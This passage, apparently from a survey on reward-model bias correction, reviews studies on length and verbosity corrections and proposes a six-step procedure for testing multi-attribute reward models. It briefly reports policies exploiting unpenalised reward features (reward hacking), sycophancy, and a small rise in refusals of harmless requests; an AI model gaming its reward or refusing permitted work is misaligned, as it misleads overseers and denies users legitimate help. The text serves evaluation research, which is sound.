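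The evidence for two of the five studies in the first row, those on calibration and direction removal, comes from the re-test above. In another of the five, Bu and colleagues tested length balancing as a baseline for their own method. The policy trained on balanced pairs wrote 125 tokens on average, down from 198 for the starting model. It won 25 per cent of comparisons with an ordinary policy and lost 45 per cent.

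ArmoRM and the original HelpSteer work are in the last group. Wang and colleagues tested ArmoRM only on RewardBench and trained no policy with it.

The survey does not include SMORM. By the survey's criteria, it would probably belong with the 12, because its policies improved according to a gold reward model, but the published checks on other features rely mainly on SMORM's own attribute heads.

A method that doesn't meet this standard may still work. Most of the 12 studies reported better policies, and the survey shows only that they could have missed a side effect. No surveyed study measured confidence in the trained policy's answers. When Srivastava and colleagues tested Crome, they found that refusals of harmless requests were 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points more common than with an ordinary reward model.

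### A test procedure for a reward model with several attributes

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing each correction on at least two starting models and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. For a reward model with attribute heads, their advice could become the following procedure:

1. **List the features before testing.** Include length, formatting, stated confidence, sycophancy and refusals. Measure them from the text or with a separate model, because the reward model's own verbosity and complexity heads may share its errors.
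2. **Fix the two rewards to compare.** Use the final combined score, with all weights and penalties in place, and estimate any length effect within prompts. Record the standard deviation of both rewards on the same answers. A correction often changes it, which alters how far training moves the policy, so rescale the corrected reward to match.
3. **Run best-of-n.** Draw answers from two starting models of different families and let both rewards choose among them. Compare the quality and features of the chosen answers.
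4. **Train policies.** Repeat the comparison with short reinforcement learning runs and several seeds. Record each attribute head's contribution to the reward as well, since a penalty on verbosity might lead the policy to raise complexity instead.
5. **Judge quality independently.** Use questions with known answers where possible, and human comparisons elsewhere. A gold reward model trained on similar preference pairs may share the bias.
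6. **Look into any failure.** If quality falls, try a quarter, a half and three quarters of the correction. If the correction was fitted to audit data, fit it again on a second set with a different source of labels.

Correcting for verbosity and complexity together is sensible, but steps 3 and 4 are still needed because the policy can learn to exploit a third feature during training.

Best-of-n takes much less compute than reinforcement learning. With 500 prompts, 64 answers per prompt and two starting models, a developer generates 64,000 answers once and can reuse them to test every version of the reward. Reinforcement learning needs new runs for each version. Two starting models, two rewards and four seeds require 16 runs, and testing three partial strengths of the correction would add 24. The published experiment needed only 12 runs, each small enough for a single GPU, but a large model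 would need far more compute. It makes sense to compare many corrections with best-of-n and train policies only with the best one or two. Best-of-n can't replace training entirely, because it can only select from answers the starting model writes.

Four seeds may also be too few. In the published experiment, they gave an interval for TriviaQA accuracy that was 23 percentage points wide. Halving that width would take roughly 16 seeds if most of the variation is between seeds.

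The conclusion also depends heavily on which features and quality tests a developer tracks. If Lamparth and colleagues had tracked only length, sycophancy and MMLU accuracy, they would have seen shorter answers and no harm. A longer list catches more problems but produces more false alarms. With ten independent features, each tested at the 5 per cent level, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one appears to change when none has. A developer can reduce this risk by using new prompts to retest any feature that seems to have changed.

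Some features, such as stated confidence, also need to be checked against whether the answers are correct. Average confidence alone would be misleading, because it also rises when a policy becomes more confident only in its right answers, which is an improvement. The developer should check how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, as the TriviaQA test did.
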